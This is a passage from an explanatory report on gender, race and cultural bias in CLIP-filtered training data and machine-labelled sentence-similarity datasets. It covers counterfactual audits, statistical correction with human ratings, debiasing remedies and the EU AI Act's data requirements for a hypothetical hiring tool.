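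| Measure (lower is better) | Random sample | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Western-centred tests, error | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Cultural diversity tests, error | 49.5% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Recognising perceived gender, error | 5.6% | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| Recognising perceived race, error | 45.0% | 43.0% | 56.4% |
| Gender lean on random images, points from an even split | 31.0 | 14.1 | 35.5 |

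CLIP filtering made the student slightly better at standard tests and clearly worse at the cultural ones. Most of that loss came from tasks that involve identifying where a photograph was taken. The random sample was also in English, so removing other languages can't be the only cause of the loss. This supports the audit's finding that the filter favours Western material.

The gender results show the reverse pattern. For the last row, the researchers showed each model random images and recorded whether it matched them more closely with the label "male" or "female". The model trained on CLIP-filtered data was much closer to an even split at all five points in training that the researchers tested. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a larger male surplus in the data produced a stronger male default. However, the filter may not have increased the male surplus in this collection.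 The researchers do not report the collection's composition by gender.

Wang and colleagues conclude that filters can hurt fairness, but their figures are weak evidence for this. Their fairness score is the average of 12 error rates, covering household income, world region, gender and race, so it measures overall accuracy on those images rather than the difference between groups. The score rose from 23.8% with the random sample to 24.9% with the CLIP filter. On photographs of household objects, the error rate rose from 67.0% to 67.9% for the poorest homes and from 34.3% to 37.8% for the richest. The gap between rich and poor therefore shrank, because errors increased more for the richest homes.

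This is the most direct evidence on how the filter affects a student model, but it comes from one training run per dataset. It also doesn't include separate error rates for men and women on an ordinary task, such as recognising their occupations. CLIP filtering could still cause a gender gap in downstream tasks, but this hasn't been shown.

### Comparisons of existing models

Comparisons of published models cover far more datasets but control less for other differences between the models. Ghate and colleagues estimated how much each family of training data added to the association scores of 131 CLIP models, compared with CC12M, a smaller dataset. The highest estimate was 0.608, for datasets chosen by a data filtering network (DFN), a model trained to select image-text pairs. The estimates for DataComp (0.360) and CommonPool (0.399) were close, so they show no clear effect from ordinary CLIP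 filtering.

These estimates measure harmless associations as well as social bias. Eight of the 26 association tests concern flowers and insects or musical instruments and weapons. A model gets a higher score if it links flowers with pleasantness more strongly, and such links were stronger in the more accurate models. Better data may strengthen associations of every kind.

A newer paper, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), compared 194 image-text models, and its results favour careful selection. In one test, the models judged whether celebrities had blond hair. Each model's score was its accuracy on the combination of gender and hair colour it handled worst, usually blond men. A model that relies on the link between blond hair and women will fail on blond men.

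| Training data | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| CommonPool, 1 billion pairs | 52.7% |
| DataComp, 1 billion pairs | 81.1% |
| CommonPool, 12.8 billion pairs | 82.1% |
| DFN, 2 billion pairs | 73.3% |
| DFN, 5 billion pairs | 86.2% |

Sarridis and colleagues describe CommonPool as unfiltered. Models trained on the same amount of filtered data did much better, but they were also far more accurate in general, scoring 77% on a standard object-recognition test compared with 54%. The larger, unfiltered version of CommonPool did as well as DataComp. The models also differ in size and design, so the table can't isolate the effect of filtering. It does show that models trained on selected data can rely less on a gender stereotype, even though Ghate and colleagues found the strongest associations in models trained on DFN data. The two studies measured different things, and a model may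 have a stronger general association while making fewer mistakes about a particular picture.

### Newer and multilingual models

Removing the CLIP filter would not remove gender bias. Wang and colleagues also trained models on up to 100 billion pairs in many languages, after removing harmful images and personal information but without filtering for quality. The models used the same SigLIP design as AligNet's teacher. They matched about 85% of random images more closely with "male" than with "female". Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs did not change this share or weaken the models' associations between gender and occupations such as nurse and doctor.

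Newer models seem to handle the blond-hair test better. SigLIP models averaged 87.0% and SigLIP 2 models 86.4% in the worst group, while models trained on OpenAI's original data averaged 70.6%. Model size was not the reason, because when Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger one did worse in 16 of 26 cases.

Multilingual versions of CLIP could in principle replace the English one and reduce the filter's preference for English captions, but they may have gender biases of their own. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested three of them in ten languages. They measured how closely portraits of men and women matched captions about criminals, among other things, and divided the difference between the men's and women's average scores by one of those averages. They conclude that every multilingual model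 was more gender-biased than its English-only counterpart.

The published figures do not fully support this. For English captions about criminals, the gender difference was 0.87 for M-CLIP and 1.00 for CAPIVARA-CLIP, compared with 0.23 for one English-only version of CLIP. But another English-only version had 1.19, which is higher than all three multilingual models if the detailed table is correct about the third, NLLB-CLIP. The table gives NLLB-CLIP a gender difference of 0.07 and lists 2.58 as a race result, while the text reports 2.58 as the gender difference.

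Dividing by an average similarity can also exaggerate small gaps. If the averages for two groups are 0.020 and 0.025, the measure is 0.25. If they are 0.002 and 0.007, it is 2.5, although the gap is still 0.005. A filter depends on the gap itself and on how many pairs lie near the threshold, so these results don't show which groups a multilingual filter would exclude. But Al Sahili and colleagues found large variation between languages, which is a good reason to check pass rates in each language separately.

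### What engineers use now

Current datasets depend less on a simple CLIP threshold than LAION did. According to Sarridis and colleagues, publicly available models now learn from data selected in several ways:

- DataComp-1B still uses CLIP scores.
- The DFN datasets use a filtering network, so a learned model still makes the choice.
- MetaCLIP and its successor use metadata to balance the data across topics. The aim was to reproduce the mix in OpenAI's original dataset, which could also reproduce its gaps.
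- SigLIP and SigLIP 2 learn from WebLI, Google's collection of 10 billion pairs in 109 languages.

Hong and colleagues audited only one version of the CLIP filter. Their findings may not apply to other filters, since the classifier in the Google DeepMind experiment produced a student with higher error rates for both gender and race than the CLIP filter did.

Some newer methods use a model to filter its own training data in repeated rounds. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that this tends to select examples that agree with what the model has already learned, and could favour popular or dominant views. If a model rarely matched women with the word "surgeon", it might discard correct captions of female surgeons, learn from fewer of them and discard more in the next round. The paper's method mixes in other data to prevent this kind of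 narrowing.

The same paper suggests filtering different groups to different degrees. Keeping the top 30% within each gender, for example, would prevent the male surplus in the audit from rising from 42.1% to 63.9%. It would not reduce the original surplus, however, and engineers would have to rely on software like Rekognition to assign each image to a group.

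## Auditing and correcting a machine-labelled similarity dataset

Engineers can test machine-made similarity labels before training a model on them. Suppose a company is building a tool that ranks job applicants. It has 200,000 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence from a job advertisement and one from an applicant's reference letter. A language model has rated each pair from 0 to 1 for how closely the sentences match in meaning, and the company plans to train a sentence encoder on these ratings.

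### Deciding which labels should be equal

Auditors change a name or pronoun in a letter, have the labelling model rate it again, and compare the new rating with the old one. Some ratings should differ, so people first have to sort the counterfactual pairs by whether the change should affect the rating.

| Advertisement | Letter | Change | Labels should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lead a team of nurses" | "She ran a ward with 30 nurses" | "She" to "He" | Equal |
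| "Payroll experience" | "Claire paid 200 staff every month" | "Claire" to "Keisha" | Equal |
| "Female counsellor for a women's refuge" | "She has counselled survivors for years" | "She" to "He" | Different |
| "Experience in maternity care" | "She returned from maternity leave in May" | "She" to "He" | Not tested, because the new sentence is odd |

The sorting should happen before anyone sees the ratings, because a large gap is easy to excuse afterwards. Two people can sort the pairs independently and set aside any they disagree on. If they disagree often, the company probably hasn't decided what its labels should measure.

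In the résumé experiments, common names got higher scores than rare ones, and replacing a name with another from the same group also changed the rankings. The audit should therefore use several equally common names for each group and include a control that swaps names within a group. If replacing "Claire" with "Emily" changes the labels as much as replacing "Claire" with "Keisha", and neither swap consistently raises or lowers them, the model is sensitive to names without favouring a race.

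### How many pairs to test

The number of counterfactual pairs depends on the smallest average gap the company wants to detect, δ, and on how much the gaps vary from pair to pair, measured by their standard deviation σ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really is as large as δ. If a small trial shows a standard deviation of 0.15 and the company wants to detect an average gap of 0.02, it needs

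n = 7.84 · 0.15² / 0.02² = 441 pairs.

Detecting a gap of 0.05 would take only 71 pairs, and detecting a gap of 0.01 would take 1,764. Each comparison needs its own set, so 441 pairs that test pronouns can't be used to measure racial bias.

The formula applies only if the pairs are independent. If the company makes ten pairs from each of a few sentence patterns, and the gaps within a pattern have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1 + 9 · 0.1 = 1.9 times as many pairs, or about 838. The labelling model only has to produce two ratings per pair, so this still takes little compute.

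Suppose the "she" versions score 0.03 lower on average. With 441 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.016 to 0.044, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel in a signed average, so the company should also calculate the average separately for different kinds of job. If the audit finds no significant gap, the interval still shows how large a gap the audit could have missed.

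The company can test the audit by planting a known bias, for example by subtracting 0.03 from every "she" label in a copy of the test data. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a similar check, in which researchers created a severe bias that any useful audit should find. They trained a hate-speech detector on data in which they had flipped the labels of comments about marginalised groups. The detector's score for telling toxic comments from harmless ones then differed by about 0.14 between dominant and marginalised groups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

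### Correcting averages with human ratings

Swapping words can't reveal every gap, because referees may describe women's and men's work differently, as people do in their own résumés, and the labelling model may undervalue the words they use for women. The company also compares labels from the original letters. The average label is 0.58 for 20,000 pairs about women and 0.62 for 20,000 pairs about men. The difference could be bias, or the sentences about women could actually match the advertisements less well.

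Human ratings of a random sample can separate the two explanations. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the machine's average and subtract its average error in the sample:

corrected average = average machine label − average of (machine label − human label).

The company asks people to rate 400 random pairs from each group.

| Pairs about | Machine average | Machine minus human, in the sample | Corrected average |
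|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.61 |
| Men | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |

Most of the 0.04 gap comes from the machine's errors. The remaining 0.01 is well within the margin of error.

The 95% interval around each corrected average is

± 1.96 · √(s²_error / n + s²_machine / N),

where n is the number of human ratings, N is the number of machine labels, and the two s² terms are the variances of the machine's errors and of its labels. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the labels 0.25, the margin is ±0.015. With only the 400 human ratings, which also have a standard deviation of 0.25, it would be ±0.025. Matching the smaller margin without the machine labels would take about 1,050 human ratings.

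With large enough samples, about 95% of such intervals will contain the average rating that people would have given if they had rated every pair. This guarantee holds however bad the labelling model is, as long as people rate a random sample of the pairs. It doesn't apply if the company sends them only the pairs that look suspicious.

Poor machine labels can make the original method less precise than human ratings alone. A later version multiplies the machine labels by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) explains that the estimate stays correct on average for any fixed λ. Setting λ to zero leaves only the human ratings. *PPI++* (2023) gives a way to choose λ automatically and states that the result always improves on human ratings alone.

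That promise depends on having enough data. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that a small sample can make the automatic method worse than human ratings alone. If the data follow a bell curve, the method helps only when the correlation between machine and human labels is at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human ratings. The threshold is 0.05 with 400 ratings and 0.20 with 27. The company can therefore safely use the method to compare all women with all men, but it might not be safe to use when looking at Black women applying for one kind of job.

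### Sampling small groups more heavily

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) propose in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, suits small groups better. The company chooses each pair's chance of getting a human rating, π. It might choose 50% for pairs about a small group and 2% for the rest. A second model, trained on the human ratings, predicts what a person would say about each pair. The corrected label is

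ỹ = g + (R / π) · (y − g),

where g is the prediction, y is the human rating, and R is 1 if a person rated the pair and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model predicts a similarity of 0.70 for pairs that people would rate 0.80, and each pair has a 10% chance of being rated by a person. On average, nine pairs in ten keep the label 0.70. The tenth gets 0.70 + (0.80 − 0.70)/0.10 = 1.70, which is outside the 0-to-1 scale. But the average of the ten labels is 0.80, which matches the human rating. The method therefore corrects averages and other statistics without making each label accurate, and Egami and colleagues warn that it isn't designed for classifying individual documents.

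Even highly accurate labels can still need this kind of correction. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, machine labels were 90% accurate, but 95% intervals calculated from them contained the true value only 40% of the time. In a real dataset about misinformation, a language model labelled 77.6% of the texts correctly, but estimates of each category's frequency were off by 9 percentage points. With 100 expert labels, the correction removed almost all of this error.

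*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets with labels from four models. Both became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Above that, both usually came closer than a small expert sample alone to the result from expert labels on the full dataset. Design-based supervised learning was often more accurate, but on one dataset it did worse than the expert sample alone, and the researchers could not explain why. Using both methods would be a sensible precaution.

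Replacing machine labels with human ones wherever people have rated a pair is simpler, but *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that this can leave bias in the results. For example, if people rate 400 of 20,000 pairs and the machine's labels are 0.03 too low, replacing those 400 reduces the average error only to 0.0294.

### Biases that the raters share

Neither method can remove a bias that the human raters share, because both treat human ratings as the truth. Suppose a fair label for a sentence about a woman is 0.80, people give it 0.75 and the machine gives it 0.70. The correction raises the label only to 0.75. If people also give it 0.70, the correction is zero and the audit detects no error. Adding more raters with the same bias would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

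The company can test its raters with the same counterfactual pairs. A rater who sees both versions will probably guess the purpose, so each rater should see only one, chosen at random. This takes far more ratings than the machine test, because differences between people and between sentences no longer cancel out. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 2,450 ratings of each version.

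A cheaper option is to hide the information from the raters. If they see "The applicant ran a ward with 30 nurses", they can't mark it down because of a pronoun, but they might still guess the applicant's gender from the job. This also won't work for the refuge advertisement, where the raters need to know the gender.

### Correcting the training loss

A corrected average shows that the labels are biased, but the encoder still has to learn from individual pairs. In *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) apply the same subtraction to the training loss:

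loss = human loss on rated pairs + λ · (machine loss on other pairs − machine loss on rated pairs).

For a group of similar pairs, suppose people give an average of 0.80 and the machine gives 0.70. Simply adding the human and machine losses would give a student that minimizes

(c − 0.80)² + (c − 0.70)²,

which is lowest when its score c is 0.75. In the corrected loss with λ = 1, the two machine terms cancel on average and leave only (c − 0.80)², so the student learns 0.80.

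The machine labels are still useful because they reduce the random variation in each training step. Their best weight depends on their quality, which engineers rarely know in advance, so Shoham and colleagues adjust the weight, λ, during training. They report better results than ordinary training on machine labels when the labelling model did badly on one subgroup of the data. But the quality of the human ratings limits the correction, and a small group may have too few ratings for the student to learn that group's correct scores reliably.

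### Removing names

Companies often try a simpler remedy first: deleting names before calculating similarity. Manchanda and Shivaswamy asked language models to delete the names of people, places and organisations, then tested 14 embedding models on ten sets of three paragraphs. In each set, two paragraphs had the same meaning but different names, and the third had a different meaning but the same names as one of them. The models were scored on how well they identified the pairs that matched in meaning, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the names in place, 13 of the models scored below 0.5. With the names deleted, all 14 scored at least 0.94.

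That test used only ten sets, which the researchers built so that names would mislead the models. A larger test, with 1,600 machine-written summaries of 100 texts, gave smaller improvements. Deleting names raised the rank correlation with human ratings for 13 models, in one case from 0.245 to 0.327, but lowered it for Voyage's model from 0.359 to 0.322. OpenAI's larger model, which was already among the best, improved only from 0.366 to 0.382.

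These tests measured accuracy but did not compare social groups. The instructions also told the language models to keep words such as "he" and "she", so the remedy leaves the most obvious sign of gender in place. Deleting pronouns as well would help, but other words can still reveal gender, as they did in the artificial CVs.

Deleting names can also remove meaning. "Claire trained Keisha" and "Keisha trained Claire" both become "trained", although a recruiter would want to know who did the training. Replacing the names with "Person A" and "Person B" would avoid this. Manchanda and Shivaswamy acknowledge that their method is unsuitable when identity matters.

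### Averaging over swapped versions

Another remedy keeps the names and pronouns but gives both versions of a counterfactual pair their average label:

new label = (label with "he" + label with "she") / 2.

If the labelling model gives the "he" version 0.80 and the "she" version 0.70, both get the average, 0.75. This removes the gap whether it came from a stereotype or from random variation, so nobody has to find the cause. The encoder should train on both versions so that it sees equal labels for sentences that differ only in the pronoun.

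No published study seems to have tested this remedy on similarity labels. Unlike averaging several raters, as Zhang and colleagues did for *C-STS*, it cancels a gap that all the raters share. But it can't correct differences in how referees describe men and women, because changing "she" to "he" leaves the rest of the letter unchanged.

Averaging does harm when the two labels ought to differ. For the women's refuge, the labelling model might correctly give these scores:

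| Letter | Original label | Averaged label |
|---|---|---|
| "She has counselled survivors for years" | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| "He has counselled survivors for years" | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The encoder would learn to ignore the requirement for a female counsellor. One solution is to leave such pairs out, which is why the company sorted them at the start. Another is to change the gender in both sentences. "Male counsellor for a men's refuge" and "He has counselled survivors for years" should also score about 0.90, so averaging the scores of the two matching pairs preserves the meaning.

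### Removing a gender direction from embeddings

If the labels are cosine similarities, engineers can try to correct the embeddings behind them. A common method finds a direction that separates male words from female ones, such as the difference between the embeddings of "she" and "he", and subtracts it:

e′ = e − (e · g) g,

where e is an embedding and g is the gender direction, scaled to a length of 1. In this invented example, the first number in each embedding is the gender direction:

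| Word | Original embedding | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) | (0, 0.6, 0.5) |
| receptionist | (0.5, 0.6, −0.5) | (0, 0.6, −0.5) |
| plumber | (−0.6, −0.6, 0.5) | (0, −0.6, 0.5) |

All three words now have a cosine of zero with the gender direction, so a test that uses this direction finds no bias. But the second number still separates the two jobs stereotyped as female from the one stereotyped as male. "Nurse" has a cosine of 0.18 with "receptionist" and −0.18 with "plumber". Anyone who knows the stereotypes of a few jobs could use the second number to predict the stereotypes of the others.

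Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that debiasing can hide a bias from the measure that defines it while leaving the bias recoverable, as Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*. This is a serious problem for similarity labels, which depend on the distances between all words, not just their distances from "he" and "she". A letter that mentions typical women's jobs could still score lower after debiasing.

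Defenders of debiasing can reply that a smaller bias is still an improvement, and that the strongest negative results come from older embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. Jeliński and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. The hiring company should therefore judge a debiased model by its results on new counterfactual pairs and in the finished tool, not by measuring bias along the direction that the engineers removed. Removing a direction also can't correct ratings that a prompted language model writes out as numbers. Adapters, which reduced the gender gap in BERTScore, need the same kind of independent test.

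### Rebalancing the data

The company could also include equal numbers of pairs about men and women. This helps if the training data has too few examples of women for the encoder to learn from, for example because a filter removed their images, but it doesn't correct biased ratings. If the labelling model gives pairs about female surgeons an average score of 0.70 when they deserve 0.80, adding more of these pairs gives the encoder more examples of the wrong score.

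The company should correct the ratings before it adds data. Steed and colleagues found that balancing the pronouns had little effect, even though their labels didn't come from a language model.

### Training matched students

To find out whether bias in the labels affects applicants, the company has to train encoders on different labels and compare them. One set learns from the original machine labels, another from the corrected labels and a third from human labels. Everything else should be the same, including the sentences, the starting model and the training settings. Human ratings of all 200,000 pairs would cost too much, so every encoder can use the same random 10,000 pairs.

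The company then measures what share of suitable men and suitable women each tool puts on its shortlist. These invented gaps, in percentage points, show how to interpret the results:

| Original labels | Corrected labels | Human labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | Machine labels cause most of the gap, and the correction works |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | Machine labels cause most of the gap, but the correction misses the cause |
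| 6 | 2 | 6 | The human raters share the machine's bias |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | The gap comes from the starting model or the sentences, or from a bias in all three sets of labels |

The company needs to train several encoders on each set of labels, because the results vary with the random seed. If the gap typically varies by 1.5 points between runs and the company wants to detect a 2-point difference between two sets, it needs 2 · 7.84 · (1.5 / 2)² ≈ 9 encoders for each set. A test on 10,000 pairs could also miss a small bias that the encoder would learn from all 200,000.

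The company should check accuracy too, including on pairs such as the refuge advertisement where gender matters.

Zhang and colleagues used a similar design to compare student models trained on the old and new *C-STS* labels. Adding counterfactual pairs to such an experiment would take little extra work and would show the effect on social groups.

A quicker check compares the encoder's internal associations before and after training. Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned language models and measured how far the models' representations of sentences about a social group moved towards those of positive or negative sentences. This shift correlated with changes in biased output in 15 of 18 settings, but in one setting the correlation was close to zero. The researchers present the check as a complement to tests of a model's output. It takes about three minutes per model, so it could help the company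 decide which encoders to examine first.

### Language models as bias detectors

Reading thousands of letters for bias is slow, so the company might ask a language model to do it. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* that spelling mistakes can distort the results. They used 3,822 short answers to questions that invite a stereotype. One question described two employees on a double shift, one of them exhausted by noon, and asked who lacked stamina. Four language models judged whether each answer favoured one of two named people or neither. The researchers then added typos or informal spelling, or removed punctuation, and asked the models again.

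The table shows the changes after they added typos to about 30% of the words.

| Judge | From neutral to biased | From biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

The typos raised the number of answers that Llama called biased by about 14%, although the answers' meaning had not changed. For GPT-5.4, the increase was only about 0.3%. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand the whole answer to call it neutral, but can pick a side from a single readable fragment. The result was consistent across questions. When several kinds of mistakes were combined, changes towards bias were more common for Llama in 41 of the 42 questions and tied in the other.

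"Biased" here means only that the judge decided the answer favoured one person. The researchers did not check whether that choice matched a stereotype, or whether the judges' original decisions were right. They also used a computer to add the mistakes to text written by a language model, and real mistakes may have a different effect.

Even so, an automated audit could mistake bad spelling for bias. If letters for one group of applicants contain more typos, perhaps because more of them are scans, a weak judge will report more bias in them. The company can check for this by adding the same typos to clean letters for every group and seeing whether the judge's labels change. GPT-5.4's results suggest that a stronger judge would reduce the problem, but the company should test whichever model it uses. People should also review a random sample of the letters that the judge labels neutral, as well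 as the ones it flags.

### Documenting the labels

Someone who reuses the dataset needs to know how the company made and corrected the labels. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, asks a dataset's makers to answer standard questions about its purpose, contents, collection, labelling, recommended uses and maintenance. For machine-made similarity labels, the answers should include:

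- the exact version of the labelling model, its settings and the full prompt
- the rules for deciding which counterfactual pairs should get equal labels
- the average gap for each group, with its confidence interval and the number of pairs tested
- who the human raters were, how the company sampled their pairs and what instructions they received
- the original labels alongside the corrected ones.

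The version of the labelling model matters because its makers may have debiased some versions and not others, as happened with ConceptNet Numberbatch. Keeping the original labels lets others undo a correction. If the company replaces labels of 0.90 and 0.40 with 0.65 for both, nobody can recover the difference from the new labels alone.

A datasheet is useful because it shows other people which tests are missing. It doesn't make the labels fair, and a company could fill one in without running any tests.

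### What European law requires

In the European Union, some of this work will soon be compulsory. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, and the company's tool is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment. A company that supplies such a system must have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The 2024 text of Article 10 lists labelling among the steps that the supplier's data practices must cover, so the duty still applies when a language model produces the labels.

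These rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. By October only one, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development. Article 10 sets no maximum gap, so the company will have to justify its choice of 0.02.

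The amendment also makes it easier to test for racial bias. European privacy law restricts the use of data about people's ethnic origin, which an auditor may need to compare groups. The new Article 4a allows suppliers of high-risk systems to use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to suppliers and users of other AI systems and models. The article has applied since July 2026, so that companies can prepare before their duties begin.

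The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that Article 4a lets a supplier use this data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and requires the supplier to delete it after correcting the bias. Swapping "Claire" for "Keisha" in test sentences requires no information about any real person's ethnicity, so the company can't rely on Article 4a for that part of the audit. It may need that permission to check whether the finished tool shortlists suitable Black and White applicants at the same rate.
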